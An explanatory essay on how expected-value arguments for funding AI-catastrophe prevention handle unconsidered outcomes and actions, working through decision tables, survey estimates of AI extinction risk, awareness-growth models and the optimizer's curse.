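# How expected-value arguments about AI risk should handle possibilities nobody has considered

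## What an expected-value argument about AI risk takes for granted

An expected-value argument ranks actions by the probability-weighted average value of their possible outcomes. The person making the argument lists the outcomes of each action, assigns each a probability and a value, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. Philosophers and philanthropists have used such arguments to conclude that preventing an AI catastrophe should take priority over most other good causes, even when a donation has only a tiny chance of making the difference. Here, an AI catastrophe means human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome caused by advanced AI.

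Nobody can list every way things might turn out. This matters more for this argument than for most, because its conclusion can depend on very small probabilities, and a possibility nobody has considered could easily be as probable as those. Writing out the whole calculation makes it easier to see how an omission affects the result.

### Rows, columns and credences

Decision theorists lay out a choice as a table. Each row is an action, each column is a state of the world (a way things might be), and each cell is the outcome of that action in that state. *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's book about reasoning with unknown possibilities, gives the example of an Australian conservationist who wants to get rid of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. Her rows are releasing a moth that may eat the cactus and continuing to pull it up by hand. Her columns are "the moth eats the cactus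 if released" and "it doesn't". If she releases the moth, the cactus is gone in the first state, and she has wasted her money in the second.

She doesn't know which column is the true one, so she has a credence in each, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Her credences have to add up to 1, so if she is 0.9 confident that the moth will eat the cactus, she must be 0.1 confident that it won't. To find the expected value of an action, she multiplies the value of its outcome in each state by her credence in that state, then adds the results. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3.

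In an invented example, an AI catastrophe would destroy 1,000,000 units of value. A donor can fund a safety programme that cuts the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%, or spend the same money elsewhere for a sure gain of 10 units.

| | AI catastrophe | No AI catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the safety programme | −1,000,000 (credence 9.99%) | 0 (credence 90.01%) | −99,900 |
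| Spend the money elsewhere | −999,990 (credence 10%) | +10 (credence 90%) | −99,990 |

The credences differ between the rows because the programme is meant to change the chance of catastrophe. The conservationist's credences are the same in both rows because releasing the moth doesn't change its appetite for cactus. Both of the donor's totals are large negative numbers, since the donor faces roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe either way. Only the gap between them matters for the choice, and the programme leads by 90 units. A quicker way to get this figure is to compare the benefits directly. Cutting the chance of losing 1,000,000 units by 0.01 percentage points is worth 100 units, and the rival use of the money is worth 10.

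A cut of 0.01 percentage points amounts to one chance in 10,000 that the money averts a catastrophe. In the other 9,999 cases, the donor would have done better to take the sure 10. The 90 comes entirely from the rare case, because so much is at stake there, which is why critics compare such arguments with Pascal's wager.

### The argument in print

The standard statement of the expected-value argument is Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They defend the view that the most important feature of actions today is their effect on the far future, and work on AI risk is one of their main examples.

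Expected-value arguments about AI risk begin with the size of the future. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts for about a million years, with ten billion lives per century, about 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) people are still to come. If people or digital minds spread through space, the number is vastly larger. The expected number of future lives is an average weighted by probability, so the largest scenarios contribute most of it even if they are unlikely. For example, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, and also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust the space scenarios.

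The argument also needs a probability. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways that AI could go permanently wrong. A superintelligent system could take over, or an authoritarian ruler could use one to entrench his power. Either state could last as long as civilisation does. Expert estimates at the time put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, and Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% over the coming century as a cautious figure.

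The last input is how much spending reduces the risk. They estimate that $1 billion, spent carefully, would avert catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. One per cent of the 0.1% risk is 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion. If there would be 10²⁴ future lives, that is as good as saving one trillion lives per $100. On the 10¹⁸ estimate the figure is one million, and on the 10¹⁴ estimate it is 100. Their near-term benchmark is antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Even the lowest AI figure is 4,000 times as high.

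The 1% is surely the least certain of these numbers. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence guides estimates of what AI safety work achieves. They defend their argument by showing how low the inputs would have to be for it to fail. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. They regard that combination as unreasonable, but grant that the matter is contentious. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, is more guarded. In his analysis, the value of a lasting improvement depends on how much better the improved state is, how far anyone can raise its probability, how long it would persist, and how long the worse state would have persisted without it. In his models, the case for prioritising the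 far future looks robust for someone willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those probabilities.

An expected-value argument about AI risk doesn't require longtermism. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. The stakes in their version are smaller, but an analyst still multiplies the probability of each outcome on a list by its value and adds the results.

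### How probable people think it is

The 10% in the running example is an ordinary estimate by the standards of 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey, which later work often cites, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The gap between the two figures implies that a minority gave very high numbers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the median stayed at about 5% across the different wordings of the question, apart from one that drew 10%. Answers depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of the 2026 public event, held at Harvard, put a similar question to their audience beforehand, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, but that audience had chosen to attend a talk on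 the subject.

Individual experts disagree even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Yoshua Bengio, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky. It warns that many of these people give no time frame and mean different things by doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also says that definitions differ, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

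The most prominent recent statement is from Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers and recently joined OpenAI's board. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports him telling an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with meaningful risks even in the next six to twelve months. Reports from the same weeks attribute three other estimates to him, which are easy to confuse. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate of about 10% for a takeover next year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, attributes to him a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence within a year that is powerful enough to overthrow the government, whether or not it does so. Mowshowitz (2026),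 in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as putting the chance of a disastrous end at 50% if development continues at full speed.

Language models' estimates vary far less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers don't amount to 241 further opinions, since the models were trained on much the same text, presumably including the surveys.

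This disagreement doesn't matter to the donor if the programme always removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, because the starting level drops out of the comparison. It is perhaps more natural to assume that the programme removes a fixed share of the risk, which in the example is one thousandth. Then a starting risk of 5% gives a lead of 40 instead of 90, and a starting risk of 50% gives a lead of 490. The lead vanishes only when the starting risk falls to 1%, so the donor's choice stays the same across most of the range of expert estimates.

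### What a missing column does

An expected value is an average over all possible states of the world, weighted by their probabilities. People who argue over whether a state has a 5% or 50% probability are arguing about one the calculation already includes. Omitting a state is a different problem, because an average over only some of the states can be quite different from the average over all of them.

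Write *q* for the total probability of the states that the donor has left out, and *d* for the programme's average lead in those states (negative if the rival use of the money does better there). Suppose that leaving them out has not distorted the comparison among the states she did list. Then:

true lead = (1 − *q*) × 90 + *q* × *d*

The donor's answer of 90 is right if *q* is zero or if *d* happens to be 90. It can be badly wrong if the omitted states favour one option strongly enough. Suppose *q* is just 1%, and in the omitted states the programme does harm, on average leaving the world 10,000 units worse off than the rival would. That is a hundredth of the loss from a catastrophe. The true lead is then 89.1 − 100, so the programme is behind by about 11. If the omitted states instead favour the programme by 10,000, its lead rises to about 189. If they favour neither option, the lead is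 89.1, close to the donor's answer.

The donor's table has no missing column, since either there is an AI catastrophe or there isn't, but possibilities she hasn't considered still affect what the numbers in it should be. The 0 under "No AI catastrophe" has to be the average value of every future without a catastrophe, including futures she never considered, and she arrived at it by thinking only about the ones she had. "Covering everything relevant" therefore requires both columns that exhaust the logical possibilities and numbers that are right for everything those columns contain.

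### Being unsure and being unaware

A commuter who leaves home under a grey sky is uncertain whether it will rain. She has both possibilities in mind and can weigh them, and credences deal well with this kind of uncertainty. Unawareness is not having a possibility in mind at all. Suppose a man chooses between two job offers on pay, hours and prestige, and it never occurs to him that one of the jobs might ruin his health. (Steele and Stefánsson mention a similar career choice.) Refining his estimates of pay and hours wouldn't bring the risk to his health into his decision.

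Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision as things stand, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Absent-mindedness therefore counts as unawareness. The early industrialists were also unaware, in this sense, that they might warm the planet, because they lacked the science to imagine it.

Conscious unawareness means suspecting that relevant possibilities are missing without being able to name them. A traveller packing for her first trip to the Arctic is in this position if she feels sure that she has forgotten something, so she leaves some room in the bag and takes extra cash. Anyone who makes an expected-value argument about AI should be in the same position, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that they are. They imagine would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the violent spread of Christianity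 and never thought of the benefits of science.

However, an overlooked consideration doesn't always count against the choice. Steele and Stefánsson's other historical case is Iceland's first hydropower plant, from 1904. Its builders arguably made the right decision, even though they didn't know about one of the best reasons to prefer hydropower to coal, the effect on the climate.

The conservationist's table left out an outcome, because she didn't consider that the moth might become a pest itself and eat native plants. It also left out an action, because she didn't consider a targeted chemical. A table can also describe outcomes too coarsely. The donor's "No AI catastrophe" covers both a future of broad prosperity and one of long stagnation, and if the safety programme makes one of these more likely than the other, her table can't show it.

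Greaves and MacAskill reply to each of these problems. They treat coarse description like any other lack of information, which can change which action looks best without making it irrational to act on one's present assessment. For missing states, they would add a catch-all entry for everything not otherwise listed. They think missing actions don't undermine their argument, because it needs only a lower bound on how much good people can do for the far future, and a better option that nobody has noticed would only raise it. (Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, disagrees and counts unawareness of options among the things that limit how often longtermism is true.) Greaves and MacAskill conclude that unawareness calls for no deep change to the method. They also claim that their numbers for AI risk are reasonable once one has taken unawareness into account, but this doesn't follow from their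 conclusion about the method. Someone can agree to add a catch-all entry and still have no idea what figures to put in it, and Greaves and MacAskill's discussion of unawareness supplies none.

Would the priority given to extreme AI outcomes survive a complete list of possibilities? A critic can't show that it wouldn't just by pointing out that the list is incomplete, since every list is, and by the formula above, omissions that favour neither side barely weaken the case for the programme. The critic needs some reason to think that the omitted possibilities count against the programme overall, and a defender needs some reason to think that they don't count against it strongly enough to matter. It may be that nobody can justify either view, which is one form of what philosophers call cluelessness.

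The example assumes that the rival use of the money is certain to gain 10, but real charities, too, have distant effects that no one has listed. Greaves and MacAskill leave the long-run effects of bednets out of their comparison. They add that their argument doesn't rule out that handing out bednets is the best way to make the far future go well, though they think this unlikely.

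## Finding the outcomes the decision table leaves out

A donor who suspects that her decision table is incomplete can start by looking for missing outcomes. She won't find them all, but she can weigh each one she finds like any other entry, which leaves her less to guess about.

### Splitting a column and adding one

Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone starts to consider a possibility she hadn't thought of before. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate it with a tenant who is deciding whether to keep renting or buy. Her table starts with two columns, one for the landlord raising the rent and one for him not raising it. Then she realises that he might sell the flat, which would leave her without a home if she had kept renting. That fits neither column, so she adds a third. This kind of awareness growth, in which the new possibility is incompatible with all those already listed, is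 called expansion.

Next she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would matter to her if she bought. Rates can rise whatever the landlord does, so she needs no new column. Instead she divides the existing ones into a version with higher rates and a version without. This is refinement, awareness growth that splits a listed possibility into finer ones. With two actions to choose from, she has gone from four possibilities to six and then to nine. (It would be twelve, but she ignores interest rates where she rents.)

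A formal test for telling an expansion from a refinement is to describe each possibility by the simple facts that hold in it, such as "buy, rent higher". An expansion adds new descriptions without lengthening any old one, while a refinement lengthens at least some old ones, as when "buy, rent higher" becomes "buy, rent higher, interest higher". *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) calls a person's awareness restricted if it lacks whole states, which an expansion would add, and coarse if it lacks distinctions between states, which a refinement would add.

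The donor's own table gives every future under "No AI catastrophe" the same value, 1,000,000 units more than a catastrophe. Suppose she now splits the futures that the programme would save, and thinks that half go well and that in the other half civilisation survives but achieves nothing worth having. The programme still removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, but only half of that reduction adds value, so its benefit falls from 100 units to 50 and its lead over the rival from 90 to 40.

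Splitting a column doesn't by itself change an expected value. The donor's answer changed because her original figure wasn't an average over both kinds of future.

Her table has no room for an expansion, since its two columns already cover every future. But people often describe their columns by what happens in them. A donor might have written "an AI system seizes power" and "people stay in charge", and only later thought of a future in which people hand over control willingly, a little at a time. Nobody seizes power in that future, and people don't stay in charge either. The new column needs a value in each row. It also needs a probability, which has to come out of the other two columns because the credences must still add up to 1. (The best-known rule for this, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old credences unchanged.)

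### Generating the columns from two lists

Most people fill in the columns of a table by thinking of things that might happen. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, construct them instead. They start from a list of actions and a list of consequences, and define a state as any complete assignment of one consequence to each action. Two actions and two consequences give 2², or four, states. For the donor they are:

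| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the safety programme | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Spend the money elsewhere | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

In states 1 and 4 her choice doesn't affect whether a catastrophe happens. In state 2 the programme prevents one, and in state 3 it causes one, perhaps because its research also helps developers build dangerous systems sooner.

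The original table included state 3 only as part of a net figure. The 0.01 percentage points by which the programme cuts the risk is the probability of state 2 minus the probability of state 3. If the donor reached that number by thinking only about how the programme might succeed, she estimated the probability of state 2 and implicitly set that of state 3 to zero. Giving state 3 a probability of 0.005% would halve the benefit and reduce the lead to 40, and a probability of 0.009% would eliminate the lead.

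Suppose the donor adds a third consequence, such as the willing handover of control. This expands the table to 3², or nine, states: the original four, unchanged, and five new ones in which at least one action leads to a handover. If she instead keeps two consequences and adds a third action, she refines the table. Each of the original four states splits in two according to what the new action would lead to, which gives 2³, or eight, states.

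Karni and Vierø call all the combinations conceivable states, and the ones a person gives some probability feasible states. In their example, French doctors in Panama, during France's attempt to build the canal, stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep the ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever, so on Karni and Vierø's account nothing was missing from either of their lists, but they had ruled out the link between the two. A donor can check for the same mistake by going through every combination she has given no probability and asking why.

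This method can't supply anything that is absent from both lists. In another of Karni and Vierø's examples, Columbus could have listed shipwreck, turning back and reaching India as consequences of his voyage, but not discovering a continent that nobody in Europe knew existed. The number of states also grows very fast. Five actions and five consequences give 3,125 states, so in practice a donor would have to group them before checking them.

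### Borrowing other people's lists

Whether a prompt will help depends on why the possibility is missing. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish several meanings of "awareness", including attending to something and having the concepts needed to think of it. In one of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Inspector Gregory overlooks that the dog did nothing in the night. He has all the concepts he needs, and he grasps the point as soon as Holmes mentions it. A checklist or an awkward question from a colleague can likewise draw the donor's attention to a possibility she already has the concepts for, but if she lacks a concept, she needs someone to explain it to her.

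Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, design a procedure for getting such knowledge out of people in auctions for complicated projects. In their example, a project involves three cost items, and no bidder knows about all of them. The first bidder has thought of items *a* and *b*, which would cost her 23 and 41, so she bids 64. The second has thought of only *b* and *c*. A mediator collects the bids, announces the combined list of items and asks everyone to bid again. The first bidder works out that item *c* would cost her 16 and raises her bid to 80. The rounds continue until nobody has anything to add. Pram and Schipper show that, with suitable payments, bidders do best by truthfully reporting everything they know.

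The donor could do something similar without the payments. She could ask several people, including some who think the programme is a bad idea, to write down separately what might follow from funding it. She could then merge their lists, circulate the result and ask everyone to revise their estimates. Working separately matters because people who talk first may focus on the same few outcomes. The merged list would still omit any outcome that none of them thought of.

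### Why one set of states is not enough

So far the donor has learned about her omissions by filling them in. Describing someone who still has an omission is surprisingly hard. Economists' usual model of knowledge has a single set of states, and an event is the set of states in which something is true. A person knows that an event has occurred if it is true in every state she considers possible. If she isn't sure whether it will rain, she considers some rainy states and some dry states possible. But there is no obvious way to model a person who has never thought of rain.

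Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that under ordinary assumptions there is no way to do it. One of their illustrations is a man having a house built who doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid him to put the driveway where he wants it. (They took it from the economist Oliver Hart, to whom it had happened.) Write *K(E)* for the states in which a person knows event *E*, *U(E)* for the states in which he is unaware of it, and ¬ for "not". They impose three conditions on unawareness:

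1. Someone unaware of an event doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it: *U(E)* ⊆ ¬*K(E)* ∩ ¬*K*¬*K(E)*.
2. Nobody ever knows that he is unaware of a particular event: *KU(E)* = ∅.
3. Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it: *U(E)* ⊆ *UU(E)*.

The second condition still allows conscious unawareness. Hart could have known he was overlooking something, as long as he didn't know it was the rule about driveways.

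The usual model also assumes that people know anything that is true in every state. Dekel and colleagues showed that if this assumption holds along with the three conditions, nobody is ever unaware of anything. The proof is one line, in which Ω is the set of all states and ∅ the empty set:

*U(E)* ⊆ *UU(E)* ⊆ ¬*K*¬*KU(E)* = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅

Suppose Hart is unaware of the rule. By the third condition, he is also unaware of his unawareness. The first condition then implies that he doesn't know that he doesn't know about his unawareness. But by the second condition, there is no state in which he knows about it, so "Hart doesn't know that he is unaware of the rule" is true in every state. The usual assumption then implies that he does know this, which is a contradiction.

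Dropping that assumption doesn't help much. If the model still assumes that people know whatever follows from something they know, it implies that a person who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing at all. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the model's use of states both as the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and as the descriptions with which the person reasons. If the driveway rule is true or false in every state, someone who reasons with those states already has the rule in mind.

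Rathke (2023) disputes the theorem in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, arguing that nobody can refute the model by assuming that people know whatever is true in every state, because anyone who is really unaware of something violates that assumption. Fritz and Lederman object that the theorem's three conditions need to hold only in states that represent real situations, not in those a modeller adds to describe what someone believes. They build a three-state model in which the conditions hold in the real state and the person is still unaware of something.

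However, Fritz and Lederman also prove an impossibility result. It assumes that anyone aware of "*A* and *B*" is aware of both *A* and *B*, and that anyone aware of "not *A*" is aware of *A*. In an ordinary model, *A* is the same set of states as "*A*, and either *B* or not *B*", so a person aware of *A* is also aware of "*B* or not *B*". That person is then aware of its opposite, "*B* and not *B*", and therefore of *B*, whatever *B* is. They think that two of the three notions of awareness they distinguish don't satisfy the assumption about "and", so an ordinary model may still work for those two.

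The more usual response to Dekel and colleagues is to stop using one set of states for both purposes. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) use many sets, which they call spaces, ordered by how much their states can describe. With three facts, each true or false, there are eight spaces, one for each selection of the facts. The richest has eight states that settle all three facts, and the poorest has a single state that settles none. Every state in a richer space has exactly one counterpart in each poorer space below it, which an analyst finds by deleting the facts that the poorer space can't express. Across all eight spaces there are 27 states, and any one fact is true in nine of them, false in nine and neither in nine.

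A person is unaware of a fact when the states she considers possible belong to a space that can't express it. This blocks the proof about the driveway. "Hart doesn't know that he is unaware of the rule" is true in every state that can express it, but the states Hart considers possible can't, so it no longer follows that he knows it.

Heifetz and colleagues apply the model to the sale of a firm. The owner has thought about a possible lawsuit but not about an innovation that would make the firm more valuable, while the reverse is true of the buyer. They are reasoning in different spaces, neither richer than the other.

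In this model, someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation, so she is missing the whole question of whether it happens. The donor can therefore look for yes-or-no questions that her table leaves open, rather than trying to think of more outcomes. For example, does the programme also speed up AI development? Does it change who controls the most powerful systems? If the answer to such a question affects the value of an outcome, she should split that outcome's column.

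### Whether every discovery is a refinement

In that model, each richer state has a counterpart in every poorer space, so becoming aware of something always splits an old state rather than adding one from outside. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all awareness growth works this way. Her example is someone with a wrapped book who has considered that it might be a novel or a collection of poems, but has never heard of short stories. Learning about short stories looks like an expansion, because a book of stories is neither a novel nor a collection of poems.

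De Canson replies that the original list implicitly included a catch-all. Orthodox Bayesianism, as she defines it, requires credences to obey the rules of probability over a fixed set of possibilities that covers everything that could be the case. By those rules, anyone with a credence in "a novel or poems" must also have one in its negation, the catch-all "something else". Discovering short stories splits this catch-all into "stories" and "something else again", much as discovering prose poems would split "poems". In both cases, the person has learned to distinguish possibilities that she used to lump together. De Canson concludes that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth without amendment.

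Steele and Stefánsson rejected this approach, though de Canson quotes them as calling it "far more elegant" than their own. Their main objection is that some people are unaware of their own unawareness. Someone who has never considered that the book could be anything but a novel or poems has no "something else" to split. An observer who knows better could add that entry to a model of her and give it zero probability, but that would describe the observer's view and not hers. They also doubt that a person can have in mind "all the other ways the world might be", since she would need some grasp of the complete set to subtract her own list from it.

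*Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent trying to learn what causes what. Surprising observations may force her to abandon her theories again and again, yet each time she is certain that the truth is among the theories she is now considering.

The two sides may be answering different questions. Steele and Stefánsson seem right that this agent has no catch-all in mind, but de Canson could accept that and still insist that a coherent reasoner would have one. The practical difference is small for the donor, who already suspects that her list is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson allow someone like her a "subjective" catch-all, which stands for whatever she thinks she may have left out. It need not cover everything else, so on their view, unlike de Canson's, something outside it could still surprise her.

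The disagreement matters more to someone judging another person's argument. Suppose an analyst lists three AI scenarios and gives them credences that add up to 1. On de Canson's view, he has given every other scenario a credence of zero, and a critic can fairly call that overconfident. On Steele and Stefánsson's view, he may have no opinion about the others, and the critic would do better to ask whether he has considered them.

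### Listing outcomes by how good they are

De Canson's point that a claim and its negation leave nothing out suggests a way to make a complete list of futures without having thought of each one. The donor can sort futures by how good they are instead of by how they come about. On her scale, where a catastrophe is worth −1,000,000 and an ordinary future without one is worth 0, she might use three classes: worse than −750,000, from −750,000 to −250,000, and better than −250,000. Every future, including those nobody has imagined, belongs to one of these classes. The willing handover of control, which fitted neither column about who holds power, needs no new column here, though the donor may not know which class it belongs in.

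She still has to say how likely each class is under each action. Suppose that the true figures are these, leaving aside the sure 10 units from the rival use of the money:

| | Worse than −750,000 (average −1,000,000) | −750,000 to −250,000 (average −500,000) | Better than −250,000 (average 0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the safety programme | 9.99% | 20.02% | 69.99% | −200,000 |
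| Spend the money elsewhere | 10% | 20% | 70% | −200,000 |

The programme lowers the probability of the worst class of outcomes by 0.01 percentage points, as its supporters hope. It also lowers the probability of the best class by 0.01 points, perhaps by delaying useful technology, so the probability of the middle class rises by 0.02 points. The harm exactly cancels the benefit, and once the sure 10 units are counted, the programme is behind by 10. No survey or experiment could detect either change, including the lower probability of catastrophe on which the whole case for the programme rests.

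The averages can be wrong too. In an example from Guerdjikova and colleagues, one of two people discussing the price of oil believes it can't fall below zero, so she takes "below $30" to mean between $0 and $30. The phrase also covers negative prices, which occurred briefly early in the Covid pandemic, but she would leave them out of any average. A donor who estimates the average value of a class by thinking of typical members likewise leaves out members they haven't thought of.

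The table also assumes that each class has the same average value whichever action the donor takes. If funding the programme made the middling futures worse by an average of 1,000 units, without moving any of them into another class, its expected value would fall by about 200 units, twice its original benefit. Narrower classes limit this kind of error. But for narrow classes alone to guarantee that it couldn't overturn a lead of 90 units, each class could be no more than 90 units wide, and the donor would need over 11,000 of them between −1,000,000 and 0. In practice she would have to estimate how the programme shifts probability between and within classes by thinking about the ways it could affect the future, so her estimates will leave out any effect she hasn't thought of.

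## Finding the actions the decision table leaves out

The donor's table has only two rows, although she could do many other things with her money. Public arguments about AI often leave out options too. Someone compares building as fast as possible with halting, and a critic objects that there are other choices. The critic is nearly always right, but how much the omission weakens the argument depends on what the argument was meant to prove.

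### What a new row can change

Suppose the donor hears of a campaign for a law requiring developers to submit their models to outside testing. She thinks the law would cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 10,000 units, and that her money would make the law 3 percentage points more likely to pass. Giving to the campaign is therefore worth 300 units.

The safety programme still leads the rival use of the money by 90 units. An action's expected value depends only on its own row, so adding a row can't change how the old ones compare. (Some other decision rules, such as minimising the greatest regret, lack this property.) But the programme is no longer her best option, and funding it would now mean giving up 200 units.

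Pointing out a missing action can therefore refute the claim that a programme is the best use of the money, but not the claim that it is better than a particular alternative. Greaves and MacAskill didn't need to worry much about missing actions because they needed only a lower bound. A charity that tells the donor its programme is the best use of her money has to consider them, because its claim covers every possible action, including those nobody has listed in the table.

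The old ranking can change if the donor learns something else when she notices the new action. Suppose she reads the campaign's leaflet and concludes that the law is 95% likely to pass without her help, and that it would make developers do the programme's work at their own expense. The programme then has only a 5% chance of adding anything, so its expected benefit falls from 100 units to 5, less than the sure 10. The news about the law reverses the ranking, and would have done so even if there had been no campaign to give to.

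Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, formally describe what happens when someone discovers a new action, such as fracking in the late 1990s. Each old state splits into more specific ones, as in Karni and Vierø's construction, but the ratios between the old states' probabilities stay the same, and so do preferences among the actions already in the table. The theory doesn't supply probabilities for the new action's outcomes. If someone already has those, Chakravarty and colleagues show that she can calculate the probabilities of the more specific states by assuming that the outcomes of different actions are statistically independent.

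That assumption may suit fracking and imported gas, which can go wrong for unrelated reasons, but it doesn't suit the donor. She puts the probability of a catastrophe at 9.97% if she funds the campaign, so independence would imply that the campaign averts about nine in ten of the catastrophes that would happen under both her other actions, and causes almost as many new ones. She can rank her options without the assumption, because she needs only the probability of each outcome under each action.

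### How long to keep looking

A catch-all column can cover states of the world that nobody has thought of. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out that a modeller can also add a catch-all for actions and treat each discovery of a new action as splitting it. But while an unimagined state can still come true, the donor can't carry out an action she hasn't thought of. She can look for more actions before she commits her money.

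The value of looking is the expected value of her best action after the search, minus the value of her best action now. Suppose her best action is still the programme, at 100 units, and a month's search has a 10% chance of turning up something worth 300. Then:

value of searching = (0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 100) − 100 = 20

She should search if the loss from the delay is less than 20 units. If she finds only an action worth 90, she can ignore it and fund the programme, so without a loss from delay, searching can't lower her expected value.

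In practice, delay reduces the value of searching. If there is a 5% chance that the programme stops accepting money during the month, the donor might have to fall back on the sure 10, so waiting lowers her expected value by about 4 units (0.9 × 0.05 × 90). The gains from searching also usually shrink over time, because people tend to find the obvious alternatives first. If the chance of success halves each month, the search is worth 20 units in the first month, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. If each month of waiting loses her 8 units, she should stop after two months.

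Sometimes the better action is a version of one already on the list. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. They seem to have to either divide it or fight over it, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Dividing the orange was already an option, but they hadn't considered dividing it this way, which suits them both.

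"Fund the safety programme" might likewise cover two versions, one that publishes all its research and one that shares it only with developers' safety teams. Suppose the donor thinks one version is worth 160 units and the other 40, but doesn't know which is which. Choosing without knowing gives her 100 units on average. Finding out before she chooses gives her 160, so the inquiry is worth 60 units, even though she doesn't expect the programme as a whole to look better afterwards. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, looking for such distinctions has positive expected value if it costs nothing and the versions might differ in value.

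All these calculations require a probability of finding something better. If delay loses 4 units and finding a better action gains 200, the donor should search when that probability is above 2%. If she can say only that it lies between 0.1% and 20%, the expected gain from searching is between 0.2 and 40 units, and she can't use the formula to decide whether to begin. London and Mohseni's agent has a full probability distribution over what she might discover, but someone who has never thought of the missing actions has little to base one on.

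The donor might benefit from knowing how often a month's search has changed the minds of people in her position. Without that knowledge, she can still justify the quickest searches. Asking three colleagues for ideas over lunch delays nothing, so it is worth doing if it has any chance of success. But she has no principled place to stop, and someone who dislikes a decision can always ask for another month.

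### Why the best-looking action tends to disappoint

The longer the donor searches, the more estimates she has to compare, and the highest is probably too high. For example, suppose three actions are all worth zero, and the donor estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Her estimates are right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because an action is more likely to rank first if she overestimated it. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

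The curse is weaker when the actions really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, calculate that if each action is one standard deviation better than the next, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, and it is truly the best 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the shortfall is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. (Their original paper had put the shortfall for the one-deviation gap at only 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

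Suppose the donor's estimates of safety programmes typically err by 60 units, and every programme is really worth 100. The best-looking of three will seem worth about 151, and the best-looking of thirty about 222. A long search can therefore appear to more than double the value of her donation without changing it.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior view of what such actions usually achieve. If safety programmes average 100 units, and their true values vary around that average as much as the donor's estimates vary around the true values, she should move each estimate halfway back to 100. A newly found action that looks worth 300 then counts as 200, and a 10% chance of finding one is worth 10 units instead of 20.

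Correcting every estimate by the same proportion doesn't change which is highest. But a speculative estimate needs a larger correction than a solid one, and that can reverse a ranking. The rival's 10 units are certain, so they need no correction. If most safety programmes achieve nothing, and the donor's evidence about this one is so thin that her estimate deserves only 5% of the weight, its 100 units shrink to 5 and the rival ranks higher. Adding a missing row to the table could not change the order of these two actions. Unequal corrections seem a more serious worry for expected-value arguments about AI risk than the existence of other actions, because estimates of what safety work achieves are so uncertain.

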